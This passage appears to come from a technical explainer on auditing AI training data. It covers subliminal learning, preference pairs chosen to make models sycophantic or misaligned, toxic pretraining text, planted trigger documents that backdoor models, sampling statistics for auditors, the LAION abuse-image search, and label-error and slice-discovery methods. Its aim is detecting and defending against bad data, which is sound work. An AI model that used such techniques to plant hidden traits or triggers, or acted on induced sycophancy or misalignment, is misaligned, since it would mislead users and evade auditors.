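Filtering can work well when the target is specialised knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data with dangerous biology filtered out. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, these models did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge than a model pretrained on unfiltered data. A model can't work out the details of a pathogen from coding problems, but it can apparently pick up an assistant's manner from almost anything an assistant has written.

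### Subliminal learning

A model can even acquire a trait from records that contain no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
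2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names cats far more than it did before.

The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Suppose that 347 would normally begin 10 of the 10,000 answers, and the instruction raises this to 30. None of the 30 answers is wrong, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject any of them. To detect the change, the reviewer would have to know how many answers would have begun with 347 without the instruction.

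In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether such frequencies are enough. They took number lists from an unbiased model and replaced each number with one sampled according to how often the biased teacher began an answer with it. In small Pythia models, these lists had 40% to 92% of the effect of the teacher's own lists. In OLMo models they had only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must also matter in those models.

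Cloud and colleagues' theory assumed that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and their experiments with different starting weights did not produce the effect. Tang and colleagues found that the effect can pass between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, but it is usually much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, those figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points.

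The effect also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In one version, the fine-tuned model named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with an original rate of 8.9%. A tester who used a different system prompt would have missed most of the change, as with conditional misalignment.

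Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA isn't necessary. It is still hard to predict when a trait will pass from one model to another.

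### Ordinary text with a hidden slant

Lists of numbers are an unusual kind of training data, but ordinary text can have a similar effect. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between different families of models, though only under some conditions.

Harmful selections can also come from an existing dataset. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested a method that scores each preference pair by how much an instruction s, such as "You are extremely sycophantic", strengthens a model's preference for the accepted answer:

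w = [log p(a | x, s) − log p(r | x, s)] − [log p(a | x) − log p(r | x)]

Here x is the prompt, a is the accepted answer and r is the rejected one. If the model assigns the accepted answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the instruction and three times the probability with it, w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method divides these scores by answer length and keeps the pairs with the highest results.

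The researchers used it to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, with each answer cut to 20 tokens. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the instruction. All five models trained on the selected pairs, including four unrelated to the model that did the scoring, became more sycophantic than models trained on a random subset. Selecting for misalignment worked the same way.

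An audit that judges records one at a time can therefore approve every record in a dataset that changes a model for the worse. Deleting every mention of the trait may not help either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, studied student models trained on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word. Related words could still pass on a preference for a company after its name was removed from those probabilities.

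A test on the whole dataset can do better. Hu and colleagues looked for the system prompt that makes a set of number lists most likely. If the teacher followed an instruction s*, the expected loss under any other instruction s is

L(s) = constant + KL(s* ‖ s)

where the last term measures how far the answers under s differ from those under s*. It is zero when the two instructions are the same, so the original instruction should fit the data best. Their search program, SALVE, recovered an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that proposed instructions after seeing examples from the data, along with the scores of its earlier attempts, never named it.

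When the researchers diluted the lists with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same mixtures at which students began to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by altering its activations instead of instructing it. Some traits may not fit into a short instruction, so a clean result from SALVE doesn't prove that a dataset is harmless.

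### Toxic text in pretraining

Sometimes a bad subset is easy to find, but removing it makes the finished model worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

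| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. A simple classifier detected toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model trained on 4chan data than from those of a model trained without it. A clearer internal representation of toxicity should make it easier to steer the model away from toxicity without disturbing much else.

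Without steering, the toxic text made the model worse. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and rose again beyond that. Strong steering also did more damage to general text prediction in models trained on 4chan. The models were small, and those trained on 4chan were trained on more text in total, which may have contributed to the difference. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount of toxic data by experiment.

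The benefit probably doesn't extend to every kind of bad data. A model can learn what to avoid from an abusive post, because the post is an accurate example of abuse. A scan with the wrong diagnosis is not an accurate example of the condition it is labeled with, and this study gives no reason to keep it.

The pretraining text behind emergent misalignment may be even harder to isolate. The web pages that Vetter and colleagues linked to misaligned characters were mostly blogs, opinion pieces and descriptions of fictional villains. Features associated with sarcasm responded to pages on many subjects, and for some of these features, no single subject accounted for more than 10% of the pages. Filtering out all these pages would remove a lot of ordinary fiction and political argument.

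Fine-tuning on the pages themselves didn't reliably cause misalignment. Pages lightly edited for format led to at most 4.58% misaligned answers, and the model with that rate also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The same model gave up to 10.42% misaligned answers after training on questions and answers that another language model wrote using these pages as inspiration. With the same training settings, questions and answers inspired by random pages led to 3.96% misaligned answers, so the subject matter contributed to the effect. Vetter and colleagues didn't have the models' pretraining data and didn't pretrain a model without such pages, so we don't know whether removing them would help.

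### Comparing with random removal

Two experiments can help a developer test whether a suspected subset causes a behaviour. In the first, the developer removes the subset, retrains, and compares the result with that of removing the same number of random records. In the second, the developer adds the subset to training data that doesn't produce the behaviour, to see whether it appears. As a control, the developer would also add the same number of random records to a separate copy of that data.

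The comparison with random removal matters because training on less data can by itself change a model. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with financial advice, misalignment fell by 6.6 percentage points, from 18.72% to 12.15%, when EK-FAC chose which records to remove. Random removal cut it by 4.8 points while leaving the proportions of good and bad advice almost unchanged, so EK-FAC's choice of records accounts for only 1.8 points of the fall.

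| Does targeted removal beat random removal? | Does adding the records produce the behaviour? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The records cause the behaviour, as with refusal in Olmo 3 |
| No | Yes | The records can cause it, but so can the rest of the data |
| Yes | No | The records work only in combination with others, or removing them damaged the model in some other way |
| No | No | The source is spread out or lies in an earlier stage, or the ranking missed it |

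A failed removal is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the bad records left behind may be enough to sustain the behaviour, as they were with the bad career advice. Developers can check how sensitive their method is by planting a known bad subset about as small as the one they suspect. If the method can't find 50 planted documents among 25,000, its failure to find 50 natural ones is little evidence that they aren't there.

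Removing whole sources is worthwhile, as well as removing the records that a method ranks highest. If one biased teacher model wrote a tenth of a dataset as lists of numbers, a judge that reads the lists would probably choose which to remove no better than chance. Removing everything that teacher wrote would easily work better than random removal, provided that someone had recorded which model wrote each list.

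## How many records must an auditor check, and which ones?

Testing a subset by retraining a model takes a lot of compute, and someone has to suspect the subset first. An auditor can instead read a sample of the records and judge whether each one is correct. Finding one record from a bad subset takes a far smaller sample than measuring how bad the subset is, and for some questions a larger sample doesn't help.

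### Finding one member of a slice

Suppose a slice contains a share p of the records. A record drawn at random misses the slice with probability 1 − p, so n random draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one member, this probability can be at most 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. An auditor needs 299 draws for a slice with 1% of the records, and about 3,000 for one with 0.1%.

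Random checks are impractical for finding the 250 planted documents that taught models to write gibberish after a cue. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. If ordinary documents were equally long, the training data contained about 155 million documents, and an auditor would need to draw some 1.9 million at random. Checking them at one minute each would take about 15 years of full-time work.

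The auditor would also have to recognise the document as harmful. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the cue and the gibberish, and a single one is easy to dismiss as web junk. Three with the same cue would be more suspicious, but the auditor would need about 6.3/p draws, or 3.9 million, for a 95% chance of seeing at least three.

An auditor who checks n random records and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 3/n. If the auditor finds no errors in 3,000 records, that limit is 0.1%, so a dataset of 100 million records could still contain up to 100,000 bad ones.

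### Measuring a slice's error rate

To estimate an error rate e to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / 0.05²

records. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that covers 95% of cases. The result is largest when e is 50%, where it comes to 385 records. If the auditor already knows that the rate is near 10%, 139 are enough.

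All of these records have to come from the slice. If the slice is 0.1% of the data, collecting 385 of them by sampling the whole dataset at random takes about 385,000 draws. If each case is labeled with its slice, the auditor can sample within the slice and check only 385. For the 2,000-case slice in Dataset B, random sampling takes roughly 19,000 draws, compared with 385 when sampling within the slice. Even 323 would be enough there, because that is already a sizeable part of the slice.

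### Why a plain random sample can't show unevenness

Suppose an auditor draws random records, marks each one right or wrong, and records only the total number of errors. The chance that each record drawn is wrong equals the overall error rate, however the errors are spread over the slices. That rate is 2% in both Dataset A and Dataset B, so the number of errors in a random sample has the same distribution for both. In a sample of 1,000, the number of errors averages 20 and usually falls between 11 and 29.

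A larger sample gives a better estimate of the 2% error rate but doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in a slice. An auditor who checked all 100,000 records would count 2,000 errors in either dataset. To tell the datasets apart, the auditor has to know something else about each record, such as its source, or draw records in groups that are likely to share a slice.

### Comparing sources

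Suppose a dataset comes from five labelling contractors, and an auditor checks 300 random records from each.

| Contractor | Wrong labels found | Expected if all five were equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 |

The overall error rate is 2%, but the fifth contractor's is 6%. A chi-square test measures whether chance could explain such differences:

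χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum includes 30.3 from the wrong labels and 0.6 from the right ones, for a total of about 31. If all five contractors were equally accurate, the total would exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time and would reach 31 about three times in a million. The fifth contractor's wrong labels contribute 24 of the 31, so the auditor also knows whose labels to examine.

The test becomes unreliable when the expected number of errors in a group is below about five. In that case, the auditor can randomly reassign the "wrong" marks among the checked records thousands of times and count how often the groups differ at least as much as they did in the audit.

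A high total is good evidence that errors are unevenly spread, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. If all five contractors used the same software, and it missed a disease in one kind of patient, their error rates could be identical. The auditor would have to compare error rates across kinds of patient instead, which is possible only if someone recorded each patient's kind.

### Drawing records in clusters

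Without slice labels, an auditor can group records into clusters by how people collected them. Records from one website, one hospital or one afternoon's labelling often have the same faults. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike records from the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than records from different clusters, and 1 if every cluster is entirely right or entirely wrong.

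Suppose the supplier stores Dataset B in 5,000 batches of 20, and 100 of these batches contain the bad slice. The variance of the underlying error rates is

0.98 × (0.01 − 0.02)² + 0.02 × (0.51 − 0.02)² = 0.0049

Dividing by e(1 − e), which is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, gives ρ = 0.25. In Dataset A, where the errors are spread evenly, ρ is about 0.

Drawing whole batches makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. Its variance grows by a factor of

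1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of records checked per batch. For batches of 20, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.25 = 5.75. An auditor who checks 50 whole batches has read 1,000 records but knows the average only as well as if 174 random records had been checked. The margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.9.

The auditor can now see that the errors are uneven. A batch from the slice has about ten errors, whereas only about one in 26,000 batches from Dataset A has five or more. The auditor can also estimate ρ. If the variance between the batches' error rates is V times what independent errors would produce, ρ is roughly (V − 1)/(m − 1).

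The chance of finding the slice depends on the number of batches checked, so for the same total number of records, it is usually better to check fewer records in each of more batches. Checking 20 records in each of 75 batches gives a 78% chance of including a batch from the slice, while checking 10 in each of 150 gives a 95% chance. The auditor will still find about five errors among the ten records from a bad batch.

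None of this works if the supplier has shuffled the records, as developers commonly do before training, because each batch is then a random sample. The auditor should ask for the files in their original order, or at least for a column that identifies the source.

### Acceptance sampling in industry

Factories have dealt with a similar problem since the 1920s. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a sample from a delivery, called a lot, and rejects the whole lot if too many sampled items are faulty. The buyer may accept a bad lot by chance (the consumer's risk) or reject a good one (the producer's risk). The consumer's risk is typically 10% and the producer's risk 5%, according to the food inspection guidance in FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*.

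For a one-off delivery, the buyer chooses a limiting quality (or lot tolerance), a fault rate so high that the lot should have only about a 10% chance of acceptance. The strictest plan in the ISO standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) has a limiting quality of 0.05%. For lots of more than 500,000 items, the inspector checks 4,601 and accepts the lot only if none is faulty. This sample size matches the detection formula, which gives about 2.3/p when the chance of a miss is 10% instead of 5%.

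A buyer who applied the standard to Dataset A or Dataset B, with a limiting quality of 5%, would check 500 records and allow up to 18 errors. Both datasets would have about a 99% chance of passing. If the buyer treated the 2,000 cases as a separate lot, they would check 125 and allow up to three errors. Dataset B's sample would contain about 64 errors and fail. Dataset A's would pass only about three times in four, so checking small slices separately also means rejecting some acceptable ones.

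Industrial standards call for separate lots. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), in the version for continuing deliveries, is intended for products from one producer using one process. If there are several producers or processes, inspectors apply it to each separately. *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an older standard from the US Department of Defense, specifies lots of a single type and composition, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. A training set that combines web pages, contractors' answers and the output of other models clearly contains more than one lot.

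Other industrial rules fit training data less well. The Department of Defense and the 2020 ISO standard both tell inspectors to sample each part of a mixed lot in proportion to its size. This gives a good estimate of the average, but a sample of 10,000 would include only ten records from a 0.1% slice. The Department of Defense also warns that its plans don't suit fault rates measured in parts per million, and the planted documents were about 1.6 per million.

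Two honest audits of the same dataset can also disagree. FAO calculates that if a supplier and a buyer use the same sampling plan, a lot can have up to a 25% chance of passing the first inspection and failing the second. So a failed repeat audit doesn't prove that the supplier faked its results.

### Testing many slices

An auditor who tests 100 slices and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each should expect about five false alarms if nothing is wrong. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each slice then has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. FAO recommends a similar adjustment when inspectors test a food for many related characteristics.

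The correction makes moderately bad slices harder to find. Suppose the auditor checks 50 records per slice and the normal error rate is 2%. Four errors are enough to flag a slice if it is the only one tested, but six are needed if the auditor tests 100 slices. A slice with a true error rate of 10% would be flagged 75% of the time with the four-error threshold and only 38% of the time with the six-error threshold. A slice as bad as the one in Dataset B would be caught with either threshold.

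A second round of checks recovers much of this loss. The auditor can first apply the looser threshold, which should wrongly flag about two of every 100 normal slices, and then draw a fresh sample from each flagged slice. A fresh sample is needed because the first one exceeded the threshold partly by luck.

For slices that pass, an upper confidence bound on the error rate is more useful than "no errors found", which means little if the auditor checked only ten records. If the auditor finds no errors in n records, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For all 100 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the auditor replaces 0.05 with 0.0005.

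| Records checked, none wrong | Upper bound for one slice | Upper bound when reporting 100 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 385 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Sampling theory can never give a low upper bound on the error rate of a slice with only ten records, but the auditor can check all ten and know exactly how many are wrong. The 2020 ISO standard similarly requires inspectors to check every item in small lots when the limiting quality is strict, such as lots of up to 500 at a limit of 0.05%. Checking every record still leaves the auditor uncertain about how well the labelling process will do on future cases of the same kind.

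### When the auditor is wrong

So far, these calculations have assumed that the auditor always judges a record correctly. Suppose the auditor catches a share s of the wrong labels and mistakenly rejects a share f of the right ones. The measured error rate is then

measured rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

If the true rate is 2%, s is 90% and f is 2%, the measured rate is 3.8%, and more than half of the records reported as errors are correct. An auditor who knows s and f can recover the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(s − f). The auditor can estimate s and f by mixing in records whose correct labels a panel of experts has already agreed on.

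These control records should come from every important slice, because auditors can struggle with the same cases as the original labellers. If an auditor catches only a fifth of the wrong labels in Dataset B's slice, the measured error rate will be roughly 11% instead of the true 51%. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Adding a specialist who reads X-rays of the rare condition may improve the audit more than checking another thousand records.

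### Sampling where the risk is highest

An auditor with some idea of where the bad records are can sample those places more heavily. Suppose a bad slice makes up 0.1% of a dataset, and a crude filter flags 1% of all records, including 80% of the slice. About 8% of the flagged records belong to the slice, so 36 random draws from the flagged records have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Without the filter, the auditor would need about 3,000 draws for the same chance.

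To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the dataset. If 1% of the records are flagged, and 30% of the flagged records and 1% of the others are wrong, the overall rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.3%. Pooling two samples of equal size without weighting them would give 15.5%. The auditor should still check some unflagged records, since the filter might have missed a different problem.

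The search for illegal images in LAION-5B shows how much targeting can achieve. The nonprofit LAION published this index of about 5.8 billion captioned web images, and developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported.

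A random sample would need about 17 million images to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the confirmed images. A sample of 10,000 would have less than a 0.2% chance.

In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview, Thiel described how the search worked. It started with a sample of suspicious records from an outside party, none of which matched known abuse images. Thiel's team then checked the records most likely to be illegal, judging by their keywords and the dataset's scores for explicit content. They submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team used confirmed images to find similar ones elsewhere in the index, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. The researchers didn't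 have to view the images themselves.

Targeting was necessary even though the matching was automatic, because PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default. Scanning the whole index at that speed would have taken almost 37 years.

LAION (2024) later compared the index with 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links from child-protection organisations, as well as those Thiel supplied. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Most of the matches had explicit-content scores above 0.99. Only about 3% of the index scored above 0.45. Sampling only from that part would have reduced the number of records an auditor needed to sample to find one of the 2,236 links from about 7.8 million to about 240,000. That is still too many to inspect by hand, so matching also mattered.

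The true total is uncertain. About 30% of the links Thiel's team checked were dead, and Thiel guessed that the real number could be two to five times what they found. LAION rejects such extrapolations and calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of those links were probably dead too. But its bound covers only material that the organisations already knew about, and its fingerprints match only exact copies, so new or slightly altered images could have been missed.

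Matching also needs a list of known bad records, which rarely exists for wrong diagnoses or bad advice. Even when a list exists, someone has to check the dataset against it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in another image dataset that had been available for download since June 2019.

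## Which methods find bad subsets that nobody has named?

Software can suggest where to look even when an auditor has no list of known bad records and no column that names the slices. Some methods search the training records for labels or content that look wrong. Others look for what a trained model's misclassified cases have in common. Both kinds of method only flag possible problems, which someone still has to check.

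### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with a model's prediction. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang designed it in *Confident Learning* (2019) to work with any classifier that outputs probabilities. The prediction for a record has to come from a model that didn't train on it, because a model that did may have memorised a wrong label. The researchers therefore split the data into four parts, trained on three and predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every part had predictions.

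The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the records labeled with it. A record counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If a record reaches more than one threshold, the method picks the class with the highest probability.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 X-rays are labeled "healthy" and 100 are labeled "diseased". The average probability of health is 90% among the X-rays labeled "healthy", and the average probability of disease is 70% among those labeled "diseased". Comparing each X-ray's probabilities with these two thresholds might give the following counts.

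| Recorded label | Probably healthy | Probably diseased | Below both thresholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 760 | 40 | 100 | 900 |
| Diseased | 3 | 57 | 40 | 100 |

The method flags the 40 and the 3 as likely errors. To estimate the total number of errors, it scales each row up to include the X-rays below both thresholds. In the first row, 40 of the 800 counted X-rays are probably diseased, which scales to 45 of 900. In the second, 3 of 60 scales to 5 of 100. The estimated error rate is therefore 5%, but most of the errors are in X-rays that show disease, where about 45 of 140 have the wrong label.

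Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after giving 20% or 40% of the images a wrong label. Between 67% and 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and it found 84% to 91% of all the wrong labels.

Natural errors are harder to find. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller ran confident learning on ten standard test sets and showed flagged records to online workers, five per record. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

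| Test set | Content | Flags that workers confirmed | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 20% | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The average error rate across all ten was at least 3.3%. The CIFAR-10 result was much worse than the result with planted errors, probably because CIFAR-10 had so few real errors to find. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector's published precision will hold on a cleaner dataset.

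The estimates are also too low, because the workers saw only flagged records. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet images and found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Since confident learning had flagged only 11% of the images, it had found roughly a quarter of the problems. Many of the problems it missed were photographs that fitted more than one label. It had found about 40% of the images for which another label was clearly better.

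Some of the false alarms were unusual but correct records, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit, so a person should check flagged records before anyone deletes them.

### Why it can miss a bad slice

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a record's true class. A leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard has the same chance of being labeled "jaguar". A bad slice breaks this assumption because its records are mislabeled far more often than other records of the same class.

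In the biased version of Dataset B, the model gives all 2,000 patients in the slice a 49% probability of disease and a 51% probability of being healthy. Confident learning's thresholds are about 85% for disease and 98% for health, so none of these patients reaches either one. The method would flag the 980 scattered errors in the rest of the data and none of the 1,020 missed diagnoses in the slice. Removing the flagged records would halve the overall error rate but leave the dangerous missed diagnoses in the data.

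If the model could not recognise the slice, it would give the same patients about an 89% probability of disease, based on everyone else's labels. That is above the threshold, so confident learning would flag all 1,020. Like a search for high losses, the method works best on less harmful errors.

A more powerful model may not be better at finding mislabelled data. In their study of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on mislabelled ImageNet images whose correct label was clear. The model that agreed most often with the original labels ranked 29th when scored on the corrected ones. It had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, so it would be poor at detecting them.

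The table of given and likely labels can still expose a fault that affects a whole class. For ImageNet's training data, the table's largest entry was 645 images labeled "projectile" that probably showed missiles. The table also revealed two separate classes both named "maillot", a type of swimsuit.

### Which suspects to check first

Expert time is usually the limit on rechecking, and ambiguous cases use up the most of it because reviewers disagree about them. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank records so that clear mistakes come first:

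score = −log p(recorded label) − H(p)

The first term is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. H(p), the entropy, is large when the model spreads its probability across several labels. Suppose two pictures are labeled "cat". If the model gives the first a 95% probability of being a dog, its score is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. If the model gives the second a 60% probability of being a dog, its score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Reviewers would see the first picture much sooner, and would keep adding labels to it until one label had a majority.

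The team simulated this process on 26,684 chest X-rays that had automatic labels and later readings by radiologists. About 13% of the starting labels were wrong, including some the team had flipped. To get 90% of the labels right, relabeling X-rays in ranked order took a third as many new labels as relabeling them at random. For the X-rays, the team left out the entropy term, which made little difference with only two possible labels.

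The ranking can fail in the same way as confident learning. In a test on photographs with 40% wrong labels, the researchers relabelled the top-ranked tenth. When the errors were random, 97.5% of these images had been mislabelled, compared with 86.8% when the chance of an error depended on the image. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that consistent errors may escape detection altogether.

### Searching text and images for unusual groups

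Some bad records, such as answers that give harmful advice, may have no label to check them against. A language-model judge can read such records one at a time. In Rosser and Lee's check, a judge found nearly all the risky financial advice. But someone has to describe the fault to the judge first, and the judge can't detect a fault that exists only across records, such as the lack of true inventions in Tülu 3's questions.

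Clustering can find a bad subset without a description of the fault. An embedding model converts each record into a list of numbers, with similar records getting similar lists, and an algorithm groups similar records into clusters. The auditor then checks a few records from every cluster. Suppose Dataset B splits into 50 clusters of 2,000 records and the bad slice is one of them. Checking ten records per cluster means checking 500 in total. Flagging any cluster with three or more errors among its ten checked records would catch the bad one 95% of the time, with less than a 1% chance of flagging any of the other 49.

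This works only if the embedding places the slice's examples close together. If they were spread evenly over ten clusters, each cluster would have an error rate of 6%, and the same rule would flag any given cluster only about 2% of the time.

Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, can show how a dataset is likely to change a model before anyone trains on it. For each record, the developer projects the recorded answer and the model's own answer onto a trait's vector, then subtracts the second projection from the first. The average of this projection difference over the dataset predicts how far training will shift the model towards the trait, and the individual differences show which records are responsible.

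The average can hide a small subset here too. If 100 of 10,000 records have a difference of 5 and the rest have 0, the average difference is only 0.05, but those 100 records rank first.

Persona vectors require the developer to choose a trait first, but a sparse autoencoder can describe a dataset without that choice. The developer runs the dataset and a comparison set through a model, counts how often each autoencoder feature is active, and lists the features with the largest differences. The list might show that one contractor's answers are unusually sarcastic or contain a lot of legal language. A person still has to decide whether a difference matters, and the method can't reveal a property that the autoencoder has no feature for.

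### Starting from the model's mistakes

A model's errors can reveal a slice that confident learning misses. When scored against the faulty tool's labels, the model trained on Dataset B is right 51% of the time in the slice and 99% elsewhere. That gap is easy to see if someone can find the slice. But if the tool had missed the disease in all 2,000 patients, the model's predictions would match the wrong labels perfectly, and only an independent diagnosis would reveal the problem.

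The k-means search on collapsed lungs was an early form of slice discovery, which needs a trained model and labelled cases that the model hasn't seen. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its few mistakes on that data are weak evidence of how it will do on new cases.

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, has four steps:

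1. Embed each case with a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and a matching phrase similar numbers.
2. Compress these numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the cases differ most.
3. Fit a mixture model, which sorts the cases into groups that are alike in both appearance and type of error.
4. Describe each group with the phrases whose embeddings match it best.

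The third step chooses the groups that make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

Here Sⱼ is a group, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, label and prediction for case i. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with appearance. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and an X-ray fits A twice as well as B by appearance but fits B three times as well as A by label and prediction combined. With γ at 1, B is the better match by 3 to 2. With γ at 0.5, the factor of 3 becomes √3, or about 1.7, so A is the better match. A low γ produces groups of cases that look alike, but their error rates may be ordinary. If γ is high, the groups are full of errors that may have nothing visible in common.

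Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known weak slice. The slice was rare, had noisy labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the right answer. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

Yu and colleagues compared Domino with their own method, MCSD, on the same benchmark. MCSD links each case to its nearest neighbours, then selects a set of cases that have large errors and many links to each other. The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked cases in a discovered group belonged to the known slice.

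| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Even with the best method, about four in ten of the cases ranked highest for a slice with noisy labels didn't belong to that slice. These scores also depend on the researchers knowing which slice to look for. A real model may fail on other slices, and a method that found one of those would get no credit. To avoid this, the Domino team also used simulated models that made no systematic errors outside the known slice. In an ordinary dataset, nobody knows all the weak slices, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method has found.

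### Weak groups in real medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Domino to medical images without planted faults. They removed the labels from the formula so that hospitals could also use it on unlabelled images. They then divided each test set into 15 groups. On chest X-rays, a model for detecting enlarged hearts was about 90% accurate in most groups but below 60% in some. When they divided the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, no group had accuracy that low.

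The most extreme group came from a skin cancer model. It contained 738 lesions, 721 of them benign. The model's accuracy on the group was 5%, so it must have called at least 684 benign lesions malignant.

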